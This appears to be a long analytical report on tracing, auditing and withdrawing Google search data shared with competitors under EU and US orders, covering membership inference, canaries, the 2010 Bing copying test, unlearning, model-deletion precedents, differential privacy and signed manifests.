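In the example, suppose the losses of the reference models follow bell curves centered on 0.313 for models trained with the record and 0.341 for those trained without it, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the audited model has a loss of 0.313, Λ is about 2.7, meaning this loss is about 2.7 times as probable if the recipient used the record as if it did not. This is weak evidence. Training the reference models also requires the recipient's code and most of its data.

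False positives further weaken the test's evidence. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 records, of which the developer used 100. The test finds half of the records the developer used and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It then flags 50 records correctly and 99 wrongly, so the developer used only about a third of the flagged records.

Tests on large language models have often done worse than this. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Michael Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods barely beat random guessing in most settings. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Jamie Hayes and colleagues, 2025) applied the stronger method, which uses reference models, to models with up to a billion parameters. It beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic conditions. The AUC is the chance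 that a test scores a record from the training data higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Those models learned from text, and a ranking model trained on clicks could leak more or less than they do. Search data also add a difficulty, because many people make the same search and click on the same result. If the recipient's own users also searched for "jaguar" and chose the encyclopedia, the model would have learned the same thing without Google's record, and an auditor could not tell the two identical records apart by testing the model.

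### Testing for the whole dataset

An auditor usually wants to know whether a developer used Google's dataset at all, not whether it used one student's tap. Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many records. The auditor compares the model's average loss on the suspect records with its average loss on similar records that the developer can't have used. With *n* records in each group and a standard deviation *s* in both, the test statistic is

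*t* = (average loss on unused records − average loss on suspect records) / (*s*√(2/*n*)).

If the averages differ by 0.02 and *s* is 0.5, then 100 records in each group give *t* ≈ 0.28, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 records in each group, *t* ≈ 2.83, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 400 tests.

Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). They distinguished the parts of a large text collection that a model had trained on from parts its developers had held back, with no false positives. Their method combines several membership tests, keeps the ones that work best on that model, and applies them to fresh records.

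The method needs a comparison group from the same source, and Google's data don't include an obvious one. The records that Google withholds from recipients contain long queries and rare words, so a model would probably have a higher loss on them even if it had never seen the shared data. Google could instead use searches from the past week, which it hasn't delivered yet, but people search for different things each week. Duan and colleagues found that differences in date had made some earlier membership tests look much better than they were. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr guessed which texts were in the training data without looking at the model, and on several standard test sets they did better than the published attacks.

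Bihe Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the need for a held-back group in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025). They trained a text generator to produce artificial examples similar to the suspect dataset, then corrected for the remaining differences between real and artificial text. The method detected the use of several text datasets with few false alarms. For search data, it would have to imitate results and clicks as well as queries, which nobody seems to have tried.

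Zhang and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2025) that ordinary membership tests can't support a serious accusation. Measuring how often such a test wrongly implicates a developer would require running it on the same model trained without the disputed data, and that model doesn't exist. They instead accept evidence that the model reproduces long passages it could hardly have produced by chance, or that it responds to canaries, which are records the data's owner chose at random and planted. Search queries are rarely long enough to provide the first kind of evidence, so auditors would mostly have to rely on canaries.

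### How Google caught Bing learning from its users' clicks

Google used canaries against a competitor long before any court ordered it to share data. Danny Sullivan reported this in *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* (2011), an article for the news site Search Engine Land. In the summer of 2010, Google's engineers noticed that Bing returned the same page as Google for "torsorophy", a misspelling of "tarsorrhaphy", an eyelid operation. Google had corrected the spelling before searching, but Bing showed no sign of having done so. By autumn, the engineers also saw more overlap between the two engines' top results.

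Google then invented about 100 queries that almost nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and manually put an unrelated page at the top of its results for each. For "hiybbprqag" it chose a seating plan for a theatre in Los Angeles. It gave 20 engineers laptops with Microsoft's Internet Explorer, the Bing toolbar, and a feature called Suggested Sites, which sent Microsoft information about the pages people visited. From 17 December, the engineers typed the invented queries into Google from home and clicked on the planted results.

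Within about two weeks, Bing began showing some of the planted pages for the same queries. It eventually did so for seven to nine of the 100 queries, depending on when Google checked.

Even seven matches are overwhelming evidence. If each planted page had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing on Bing by coincidence, which is far too high for a nonsense word paired with an unrelated page, the chance of at least seven matches would still be about one in 70 billion. Google could also check for matches without Microsoft's help, since anyone could type the queries into Bing.

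Microsoft didn't deny using the clicks. Harry Shum, who ran Bing's development, replied that Bing used more than 1,000 signals and that browsing data from customers who had agreed to share it was a small part of these. He called the experiment a "spy-novelesque stunt" that produced extreme results for very rare queries. A day later another Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, denied that Bing copied anyone's results and compared Google's method to click fraud.

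Google showed that clicks on its results could determine what Bing displayed. But Bing had no other information about a word like "hiybbprqag", so the test didn't show how much clicks mattered for ordinary queries. Mehdi's complaint about click fraud was technically apt, since a canary is a false record planted to change a system's behaviour. The planted pages did no harm only because nobody else was searching for those words.

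The 91 or more queries without a match are equally informative. If each canary has a 7% chance of appearing, someone who plants ten has about a 52% chance of seeing at least one, so finding none would mean very little. Raising that chance to 95% would take 42 canaries.

### Canaries in the shared data

The same trick would need changes to work in the European dataset. The allow list would filter out "hiybbprqag", so a canary would have to combine ordinary words. It is also unclear whether Google may plant records at all, because it must exclude machine-generated searches and, after the privacy steps, share everything else unaltered.

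Canaries have a great advantage over other tests because the person planting them can know the false positive rate exactly. Suppose Google writes 1,000 similar artificial records and includes only one, picked at random, in the data. If a developer never used the data, the chosen record is equally likely to hold any rank by loss, so the chance that it has one of the ten lowest losses among the 1,000 is exactly 1%.

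Detecting a canary in a large language model can still be hard. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted artificial sentences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They couldn't reliably detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. They detected longer ones repeated 1,000 times with an AUC of 0.75, but a developer could find and delete text repeated that often.

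*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), by Ashwinee Panda and colleagues, introduced canaries that are easier to detect. In a small language model, the researchers detected 49.6% of them with a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for an earlier design. But the strongest of these canaries use tokens that don't occur in the rest of the training data, and the allow list is meant to remove such rare strings.

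Another approach changes existing text slightly instead of adding new text. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), Saksham Rastogi and colleagues used a language model to reword each question in a benchmark several times, giving every version a different hidden statistical pattern. They published one version and kept the others private. A model trained on the published version gave it a higher probability than the private ones, and the difference was detectable even when the benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the training text. Using this method on search data would mean rewriting people's queries, which would damage the data in much the same way as the replacement plan that the Commission rejected.

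The public results page remains the best place to look when auditing a search engine. A ranking canary can appear there as a strange result for a rare query, as it did on Bing, whereas a canary in a language model might appear only as a tiny change in the model's probabilities.

### Tracing an output back to the data

Sometimes an auditor has the developer's full cooperation and wants to know why the model produced a particular result. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, presents a tool that compares a language model's answer with the model's entire training text, several trillion tokens, and displays the passages that match word for word within a few seconds. The tool works because the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the training data of its OLMo models.

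A recipient of Google's data could build something similar inside the segregated environment for an autocomplete or query-rewriting model. The auditor could then see whether a suggested query appears word for word in the shared data. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that record, since the same phrase might appear in the recipient's own logs. A ranking model outputs no text for the auditor to match.

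Other tools try to measure influence. If *f*(*D*) is a model's output after training on the data *D*, the influence of a batch *B* is

*f*(*D*) − *f*(*D* without *B*).

If the encyclopedia's lead over the car maker's site is 1.0 with all the data and 0.7 without Google's records, those records contributed 0.3. Calculating this exactly requires training the model twice, which is practical for a small ranking model but not for a large language model. Researchers therefore estimate the contribution from the model's weights. Tyler Chang and colleagues did this for a language model with eight billion parameters in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). The passages that most influenced an answer often didn't state the fact it gave, and an ordinary text search was better at finding the ones that did. An auditor who relied on text matching alone could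 therefore blame the wrong records.

### Proving what went into a model

Cryptography could let a developer prove its account of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) describes such a scheme. Before training, the developer gives the auditor a hash, a secure kind of checksum, for each data file. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals. The auditor then picks some of the intervals, repeats the training steps from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the copy at the end.

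The verifier has to see the data and the weights to do this. A zero-knowledge proof avoids that by showing mathematically that the developer carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built one for neural network training in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). A verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took more than ten minutes for every training step of an image model with ten million parameters. At ten minutes a step, a training run of 100,000 steps would take nearly two years to prove.

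*ZKPROV* (2025), by Mina Namazi and colleagues, connects a language model's answers to a dataset that an authority has approved, which takes less computation than proving each step of the training. This could help a recipient show that a model used the dataset the recipient declared. It would be less useful for detecting that the recipient had also used other data.

Proofs of this kind work best for a ranking model inside the segregated environment. If Google signed its daily files, an auditor could confirm that the recipient had trained the model on exactly those files. To prove that a chatbot's language model had not been trained on Google's data, the developer would have to account for every file in a much larger training set. Even a complete account might not reveal derived data, because a file of page labels made by the search model would look like any other file of labels.

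A watermark could help trace some of that material. Tom Sander and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that when a language model hides a statistical pattern in the text it writes, another model trained on that text picks up traces of the pattern. In favourable conditions, they could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A recipient could in principle watermark the queries that its search model rewrites. But a rewritten query has only a few words in which to hide a pattern, a ranking model's scores contain no words, and the recipient would have to add the watermark itself.

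## Can shared data be withdrawn after models have been trained on them?

A recipient can erase the files it got from Google, but this doesn't change a model already trained on them. The question could come up if the 13-month retention limit expires or if a recipient breaks its contract and loses access. It could also come up if someone named in a query, like the dentist in Cork, objects, or if a court annuls the order after Google has delivered data. No recipient has publicly faced any of these situations yet, so the answers below come from the rules, earlier cases about other data, and experiments on other models.

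### What erasure reaches

The European contract requires recipients to erase the data securely within 13 months. This should include backups. A recipient that encrypts each daily batch with a separate key can make every copy of a batch unreadable by destroying its key. The ban on downloading data to staff computers also helps, because it should leave few stray copies to find.

The limit substantially reduces the damage from a leak. At roughly 13 billion records a week, a recipient that keeps everything for 13 months holds about 735 billion records at a time. Without the limit, it would hold about 3.4 trillion after five years.

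But the recipient keeps much of what it gained from the data. The ranking model's weights are unchanged, as are any earlier versions the engineers saved. If the student's tap on the "jaguar" article led the recipient to crawl that encyclopedia, its pages stay in the recipient's index. Another team still has the labels that the ranking model produced for it. An autocomplete model that has memorised someone's query can still reproduce it after the recipient erases the original record.

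### One batch over three years

Suppose a recipient gets a batch in month 1, trains a ranking model on it in month 2 and uses the model for three years.

| Month | What happens | What an auditor can still examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The batch arrives | The batch and its access logs |
| 2 | The recipient trains and tests the model | The batch, the logs, the model and the test results |
| 13 | The recipient may delete the access logs from month 1 | The batch, the training logs, the model and the test results |
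| 14 | The recipient must erase the batch and may delete the training logs | The model and its documentation |
| 36 | The model still ranks pages | The model and its documentation |

Suppose the owner of a small website complains in month 20 that false clicks have pushed its pages down. The auditor can see that the model scores the site low and that the developer listed the month 1 batch as training data. But the auditor can't look for the false clicks in the recipient's files, retrain the model without them or test whether the model has memorized them. Google might still have the records, but the published descriptions of the measures don't mention a duty to keep a copy of each batch it sends.

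The privacy rule therefore removes evidence that a provenance audit needs. The yearly audits limit the loss a little, because a batch kept for the full 13 months should still exist during one of them. But 13 months is a maximum, and a recipient that erases its data sooner could leave the auditor with nothing to compare. The US judgment sets no time limit, which helps auditors but gives less protection to the people whose data is shared.

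### Google's argument that disclosure is irreversible

Google has made this argument in both courts. In its American filings, it said the order would force it to "irreversibly disclose" valuable assets and user data while its appeal was pending, according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. Google called the disclosure of confidential information to competitors a textbook case of irreparable harm, and said it could never recover the value of what it had to license. It said users, who aren't parties to the case, also have an interest in what happens to their searches.

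The government replied that the request was premature, because much work remained before any sharing could start. Google answered that waiting could lead to emergency filings later. Judge Mehta agreed with the government in May 2026, but he didn't reject the argument about harm. MLex reports that he told the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can renew its request.

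Google told the court that once competitors had its index data, "confidentiality will be lost for all time", and that no appeal could make the data secret again. In a February 2026 brief, Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, replied that this "proves too much", because by the same logic any order to share information would have to wait until every appeal was over. It pointed out that courts have often made monopolists disclose proprietary information, and that a spam score is a snapshot that loses value as Google updates its methods. It also argued that a delay would cause harm that is hard to undo, because Google could use the time to extend its dominance from search to AI.

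These are good legal answers, but they don't show that anyone could reverse the disclosure. The point about snapshots applies only partly to search data. A model trained on last year's searches will be poor at ranking today's news, but it may still correctly return results about the chess opening when people search for "grand prix attack".

Euronews reports that Google warned of "irreversible harm" when it appealed the EU orders in September. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* lists the grounds as weaker privacy safeguards and security risks for European users. These grounds support a claim of irreversible harm better than lost profits would, because money can often compensate a company later but can't make a leaked search private again. But only harm to Google itself can justify a suspension, so harm to users may not be enough.

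An older case suggests this will be difficult. In 2004, the president of the same court, then called the Court of First Instance, refused to suspend an order requiring Microsoft to disclose technical information to makers of competing server software. Microsoft had also argued that it couldn't take the information back, but the president found that the company hadn't shown serious and irreparable harm. Google's case differs because its data contain information about people, though the anonymisation and the audits are meant to address that.

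The European Commission doesn't discuss reversal in its published questions and answers on the decision. It stresses that Google keeps its incentive to innovate because recipients get only a reduced version of its data. It also says the seven-day delay and the five-year limit on access are meant to push recipients to develop their own technology. On this view, recipients are supposed to keep what they learn. Whether that counts as harm to Google depends largely on whether the order was lawful, which the main case will decide.

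The Commission can stop future deliveries if the measures prove unsafe. It can reopen the decision or, as PPC Land notes, urgently suspend an obligation under Article 10(4) of the DMA. Neither step would by itself remove anything from a model that a recipient had already trained.

### Can anyone order a recipient to delete a model?

Neither search order appears to require that shared data be withdrawn from trained models. The European terms cover erasing the data and documenting the models, and the American judgment has no express rule on deleting models. The rules on terminating access and the licences could add stricter requirements. During the proceedings, Alphabet asked for the right to appoint an auditor, at its own expense, to verify that recipients had deleted the data. It also argued that contractual penalties would be unenforceable in Ireland and the United Kingdom. PPC Land's account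 of these requests doesn't mention deleting models.

A recipient that broke its contract could therefore lose the daily batches but keep the model it had built with them. If the breach was training a general-purpose model, the recipient would keep the forbidden model unless a court or regulator intervened.

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models in other cases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to delete the data and the algorithms derived from them. A 2021 FTC settlement required Everalbum, whose photo app had misled users about face recognition, to delete the models it had developed with their photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built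 on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete its face recognition images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

These orders show that a regulator can treat a model as the product of a violation, but they all targeted companies the FTC accused of obtaining or using data improperly. They are a reasonable precedent for a recipient that trains a forbidden model or a company that trains on leaked search data. They are a much weaker precedent if a court annuls the data-sharing order, because recipients would have obtained the data openly, paid for it and followed the rules in force at the time.

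If Google won on liability in the United States, its duty to share data there would end, but a win in Luxembourg would annul only the Commission's decision. Article 6(11) would still require Google to share search data in some form. A judge would then have to work out which data Google should never have supplied before considering what to do about the recipients' models.

For personal data, European regulators have guidance on models in the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The opinion says that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, has to be insignificant. The opinion then considers what happens if the developer processed the training data unlawfully:

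- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators have to decide case by case whether the original violation makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company uses such a model, that company should check beforehand whether the developer had obtained the data lawfully.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the original violation shouldn't affect its later use.

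A regulator can still punish the original violation. The opinion mentions fines, temporary limits on processing, and erasing the unlawfully processed data. If erasing only that data isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole training dataset or the model, if this is proportionate.

A search autocomplete model that suggests "lawsuit" after the dentist's name may well contain personal data, so the dentist has a plausible claim against it. A ranking model that only produces scores is more likely to be anonymous, so it would probably stay in use even if someone objected to the data. The ranking model is also the one that competes with Google, so privacy law gives people some protection against being exposed by a model but does little to restore Google's commercial advantage.

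### Removing data without deleting the model

Machine unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The strictest version requires the result to be statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained without those data.

Shared data is easy to withdraw from a model that only counts. In the earlier example, the popular query had 60,000 clicks for the encyclopedia article and 40,000 for the car maker's site, which gave the article a lead of ln(60,000/40,000), or 0.405. If a withdrawn batch supplied 15,000 of the article's clicks and 4,000 of the car maker's, the recipient subtracts them and gets ln(45,000/36,000), or 0.223. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) uses this idea to rewrite some learning methods as sums, which a developer can update when someone withdraws a record. Even this simple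 method fails if the recipient has erased the batch without keeping its totals, because it no longer knows what to subtract.

A neural network is harder because it learns in steps that build on one another. In a basic training method, the weights after step *t* + 1 are

*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) − *η* · *g*(*w*(*t*), *B*(*t*)),

where *B*(*t*) is the group of examples used at that step, *g* shows how the error changes with each weight, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. Removing one group changes the next set of weights, which changes every later adjustment. The developer can't just subtract the original adjustment at the end.

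Retraining from scratch without the withdrawn data removes its influence but can take a lot of computation. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. They also saved copies of each model during training. To remove a record, they retrained only the model that had used it, starting from the last copy saved before the record was used. With ten equal parts and frequent copies, removing a random record would take about 5% of the original training on average. Each model trains on fewer examples, however, which is a drawback for search because rare queries have few examples to begin with.

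Other methods adjust the finished model, typically by training it to do badly on the unwanted data while keeping its other abilities. They take less computation, but in recent tests on language models, much of the unwanted knowledge evidently stayed in the weights. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. The models kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average, but this rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights with less precision, a common way of saving memory. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues found that they could undo leading methods with as few as 16 steps of further training.

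Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested a case closer to false clicks in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025). They specified exactly which records to remove, yet several practical unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. None of these experiments used a ranking model trained on clicks, so the results might differ for such models. But they give a regulator good reason not to accept a company's word that it has removed the influence of particular data from a model.

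A more promising approach is to train a new model on the outputs of one that has gone through unlearning. Bruce Lee and colleagues reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that this was nearly as robust as full retraining, but it took 60 to 80% as much computing power. A recipient with a small ranking model might as well retrain it.

### Returning to an earlier version

The most reliable remedy for a recipient is to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on the withdrawn data, then repeat the later training without that data. The European rules may make such a version easier to find. A recipient can't combine its own logs with Google's data, so it might train a model on its own logs first and then move it into the segregated environment for further training. A copy saved just before that move would be free of Google's data.

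To restore an earlier copy of the model, the recipient needs to know which copy predates the withdrawn data, and which batches it used afterwards, in what order and with what settings. It also has to find every model that descends from the affected one, including any that learned from its labels. Without records of these details, engineers might restore a version already trained on the withdrawn data, or replace a ranking model but leave its errors in an autocomplete model that learned from it.

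The retention limit can prevent even a careful recipient from repeating its training in full without a bad batch. Suppose the recipient discovers in month 20 that a batch from month 3 was full of false clicks. It still has a clean copy of the model from the end of month 2, but it has had to erase the batches from months 4 to 6, so it can retrain that copy only on the batches from month 7 onwards. If it had found the problem before month 17, it would still have had every batch after month 3 and could have repeated the training in full.

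## How could a data-sharing order keep the data traceable?

An order can control where recipients use the data, so that one system logs everything they do with it. It can also require records that identify each batch wherever it goes. The European decision does a little of both, while the American judgment leaves most of this to the licence and the Technical Committee. Neither order was written mainly to preserve provenance, so any assessment of how well the tools below would fit them is largely inference.

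### Ways of giving access

The ratings in this table are also inferred from how each method works. The only search data a rival has received under a mandate so far came as a download.

| Access | Traceability | Privacy | Usefulness to rivals | Supplier's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded records | Depends on each recipient's records | Depends on the anonymisation and on every recipient's security | High | Low after delivery |
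| Environment run by the supplier | High, but the supplier keeps the log | Fewer copies | Depends on the tools the supplier offers | High |
| Environment run by a neutral body | High | Fewer copies, but one large target | High if well equipped | Limited to preparing the data |
| Training where the data sit | High for models trained there | Recipients never see the records, though models can leak them | Moderate, since errors are hard to investigate | Depends on who runs the system |
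| Synthetic data | Low, since no record matches a real search | Good if the generator hasn't memorised people's queries | Good for testing, poor for rare queries | High |
| Statistics with differential privacy | Low for single records | Mathematical guarantee | Good for popular queries only | High |

The European scheme gives each recipient its own copy of the data to keep in a segregated environment. The April draft would have required an API, which a recipient's software could use to fetch new data. Alphabet objected that this would need new infrastructure, could open a route into its systems and would let rivals copy its results. According to PPC Land, under the final version Google is instead to deliver the data as it does internally, as far as that is feasible. Having their own copies lets recipients use whatever software they like. But each recipient will also keep its own logs, and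 an auditor may find that no two sets are alike.

### Why the Commission refused an environment hosted by Alphabet

Some proposals in the consultation would have let recipients use the data only inside a system run by Alphabet. That restriction would help auditors, since a single log could record every program that read the data. It would also leave fewer copies to steal.

The Commission refused because of its own difficulties with RIDGE, the Alphabet cloud system that had delayed tests by the Commission's experts. In March, Alphabet reported that the system had reached its maximum number of accounts. Most of Alphabet's testers were internal engineers who didn't need RIDGE.

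Alphabet had built RIDGE for another purpose, so the episode is weak evidence about a system designed for paying recipients. The conflict of interest is a better reason to refuse. When Alphabet suggested offering separate datasets for separate uses, the Commission objected that recipients would have to reveal their plans to a competitor, and that the competitor would then decide what uses to support. A host would learn even more, because it could see which programs a rival ran and how often. It could also slow a rival down and blame a technical fault.

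The refusal has a drawback, however. Google complains on its programme page that it must supply personal data and "only then rely on the recipients' internal data segregation". The description is fair, although Google has an interest in making the scheme sound alarming.

### Neutral hosts and training where the data sit

A neutral host could provide the single log without letting Google see its rivals' work. Health research already uses this model. The European Health Data Space, an EU law adopted in 2025, will require researchers who reuse patient records to work in secure environments and take out only anonymous results.

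Hosting search data would take much more capacity. A host would receive about 1.9 billion records a day and need enough computing power to train several companies' models on them. Google would still filter the data first, so a neutral host couldn't verify what had been removed.

The European rules also conflict with a compulsory host, because they require each recipient to keep the dataset under its own effective control. But they let subcontractors work inside the segregated environment, so several small search engines could perhaps hire the same subcontractor and share the cost of security and logging, provided the subcontractor kept their copies separate. This reading of the rules is an inference, and an auditor might not accept it.

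Under a stricter arrangement, the recipient sends its training program to the data and gets back only the finished model. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on medical records, works in a similar way. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, and the platform runs them on the real records and publishes a log of what ran. If a search host did the same, its software could record which batches of data each model used, so nobody would have to rely on an engineer's memory.

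The drawback is that engineers could not freely look at the data, which is how they learn a great deal. An engineer who wondered why a model showed motor racing to people searching for "grand prix attack" would want to read the records, and the host would have to refuse or check every request. The recipient would also have to trust the host with its code. Neither order provides for this kind of access.

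### What differential privacy would allow

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's data can change what a publisher releases. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* · Pr(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*.

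A small *ε* means the output would look almost the same without that person's data, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by *ε* fails. Publishers usually get this guarantee by adding random noise to totals.

If one person could contribute up to 1,000 clicks to the whole table, a standard method with *ε* = 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400 to each total. This would hardly affect the popular query, with 60,000 clicks for the encyclopedia article and 40,000 for the car maker, but it would make the rare query's totals of 12 and eight meaningless.

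More noise or less, the query text itself is a bigger obstacle. If only one person typed a query, it can't appear in the dataset without that person. The formula then limits the chance of publishing it to *δ*, which might be one in a billion. For a query typed by *n* people, applying the formula repeatedly gives

Pr(published) ≤ *δ*(e^(*nε*) − 1) / (e^*ε* − 1).

With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = one in a billion, a query needs at least 21 users to have an even chance of appearing. That is close to Google's old threshold of 30, which removed nearly all unique queries. This supports the judgment of the Commission's adviser, Ted, that formal guarantees of this kind would be largely incompatible with keeping the data reasonably useful.

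Such statistics would also do little for provenance, because outsiders cannot trace a total back to the searches behind it, even if the publisher documents exactly how it produced the total.

### The synthetic sample

Sample B, the European test file, consists of synthetic data, which a program generates after learning the patterns in real records. It has at most 10 million queries, about half a percent of one day's real records. To get it, a company must be eligible and pay a fee, but it doesn't need an auditor's report first.

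Google must explain clearly how it produced the sample. This is the right kind of provenance for synthetic data, because an artificial query has no original to trace. A careful explanation would include the generator's version, the dates of the searches it was trained on, and the privacy measures Google applied to those searches.

The sample would be a poor replacement for the real data. If the training data includes only a few searches for "grand prix attack" by chess players, the generator might attach racing results to the query or copy one player's record too closely. The Commission uses synthetic data only for testing, which seems sensible.

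### A signed manifest for each batch

Since recipients will hold copies, traceability in Europe depends mostly on the records that accompany the data. The simplest such record is a manifest, a small file that describes a batch. It would give the date, a version number, the number of records, the versions of the allow list and the detectors, and a hash of the data. Google would sign it digitally, so anyone could check who issued it and whether it had changed.

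Version numbers matter because suppliers correct mistakes. If Google replaces a batch, as it did with the Irish test data in 2025, two teams could train on different files that are both named "3 March".

The published descriptions of the European decision don't mention a manifest, but nothing in them forbids one, since a manifest would be a separate file and wouldn't change any record. Google must already deliver the data in daily batches with dates. In the United States, the court could require a signed manifest with the explanation that Google must give of each dataset.

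### A log of what Google withheld

A full log would list the reason each record is missing, such as a rare word, excessive length, a small user group or invalid traffic. The EU order requires part of this information, as quarterly figures for each privacy measure and detector. Quarterly averages are too coarse to show why searches in one language disappeared on a particular day.

Daily counts of withheld searches by language and region would help, but very small counts could expose people. Differential privacy suits these counts much better than it suits the queries. Suppose Google withholds 4,000 Estonian searches in a day and no person made more than 20 of them. With *ε* = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 28, which is less than 1% of the count. Each release would weaken the protection because the *ε* values add up, so weekly counts might be better. Neither order asks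 for this use of differential privacy, which is an inference from the method.

Only the regulator should be able to see why Google withheld individual records. Google could log each reason with a random number instead of the query, since a list of withheld queries would contain passwords and private names. In the United States, Google's explanation of each dataset could include such a log, unless the plaintiffs restrict it.

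### A register of training runs

For each training run, the register would list the batches, code version, settings, starting model and finished model, and any later model trained on the finished model's outputs. As published, the European duties to document models and log access don't require recipients to list the batches used to train each model.

Google can't add its own contract terms, but when the Commission revises the measures, it could require recipients to keep a register. Until then, an auditor could accept a register as good evidence of compliance, and recipients might keep one for their own benefit. In the United States, the licence could require a register.

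A European regulator investigating a suspicious model could also check Google's public list of recipients to see whether its developer had received the data lawfully.

### Canaries that only a monitor knows

Records planted in the data, called canaries, could show whether a company had used the data without saying so. If Google planted them, it would be collecting evidence against its competitors with records that nobody else could check. An independent monitor could choose them instead and reveal them only after testing a model.

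The EU rules on invalid traffic and unaltered fields seem to prohibit canaries, so the Commission would have to write an exception. The published terms of the American judgment contain no such rule, and the plaintiffs might be able to treat canaries as a security safeguard.

Google may be able to mark copies without adding false searches. It already gives each mini-session a random identifier. If it gave every recipient a different set of identifiers, a leaked file would show whose copy it was. The identifiers carry no information about the search, so this method appears to be compatible with the European rules, though no published proposal suggests it. A thief could remove the mark by deleting the identifiers, and the mark wouldn't show up in a trained model.

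A monitor could also withhold one in every 10,000 records from everyone, chosen at random, or about 186,000 a day. That would give auditors the comparison group that dataset inference requires, and recipients would lose almost no data. But it would again need an exception, because Google would be withholding records that had passed every privacy test.

### A sealed archive

Recipients have to erase the data after 13 months, but an archive would preserve it as evidence. The archive's operator would keep an encrypted copy of each batch and open it only for a specific investigation. The operator could split the key among the Commission, a privacy regulator and an auditor, so that any two of them would have to cooperate to open a copy.

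A European recipient can't run such an archive itself, because of the retention limit and the ban on sharing data with third parties. Google or a neutral body could run it if the order gave them a legal basis for keeping the personal data of people named in queries. American recipients could keep their own copies unless the licence sets a time limit.

The archive needn't hold every record. A random 1% sample would contain about 200 clicks from a campaign of 20,000 false ones, enough to study the pattern. But an attacker might need only ten false clicks for a rare query, and the sample would have only about a 10% chance of containing any of them.

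### A worked example with a hash tree

Suppose Google delivers eight daily batches, *B*₁ to *B*₈. A recipient trains a ranking model on some of them, and an auditor later wants to check the recipient's list of the batches it used. A hash tree, which Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, lets Google commit to all eight batches with one short code.

1. Google calculates a hash of each batch, *h*₁ = *H*(*B*₁) and so on up to *h*₈.
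2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), where ‖ means "followed by". This gives *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈.
3. It repeats this to get *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and then the root, *R* = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈).
4. It signs *R* with the date and publishes it.
5. The recipient trains the model and enters *B*₁, *B*₂ and *B*₃ in its register.
6. To check *B*₃, the auditor hashes the recipient's file and combines the result with *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. If the answer is *R*, the file is the one Google committed to.

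Changing a single click in *B*₃ would change *h*₃ and therefore the root. The auditor needs few extra hashes even when the tree is large, only nine for 13 months of daily batches.

Every recipient can also compare the published root with its own files, so Google couldn't quietly send one rival a worse version of a batch. If Google used different session identifiers for each recipient, it would have to leave them out of the hash. Web browsers rely on the same idea to catch fraudulent security certificates. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, issuers record their certificates in public hash trees.

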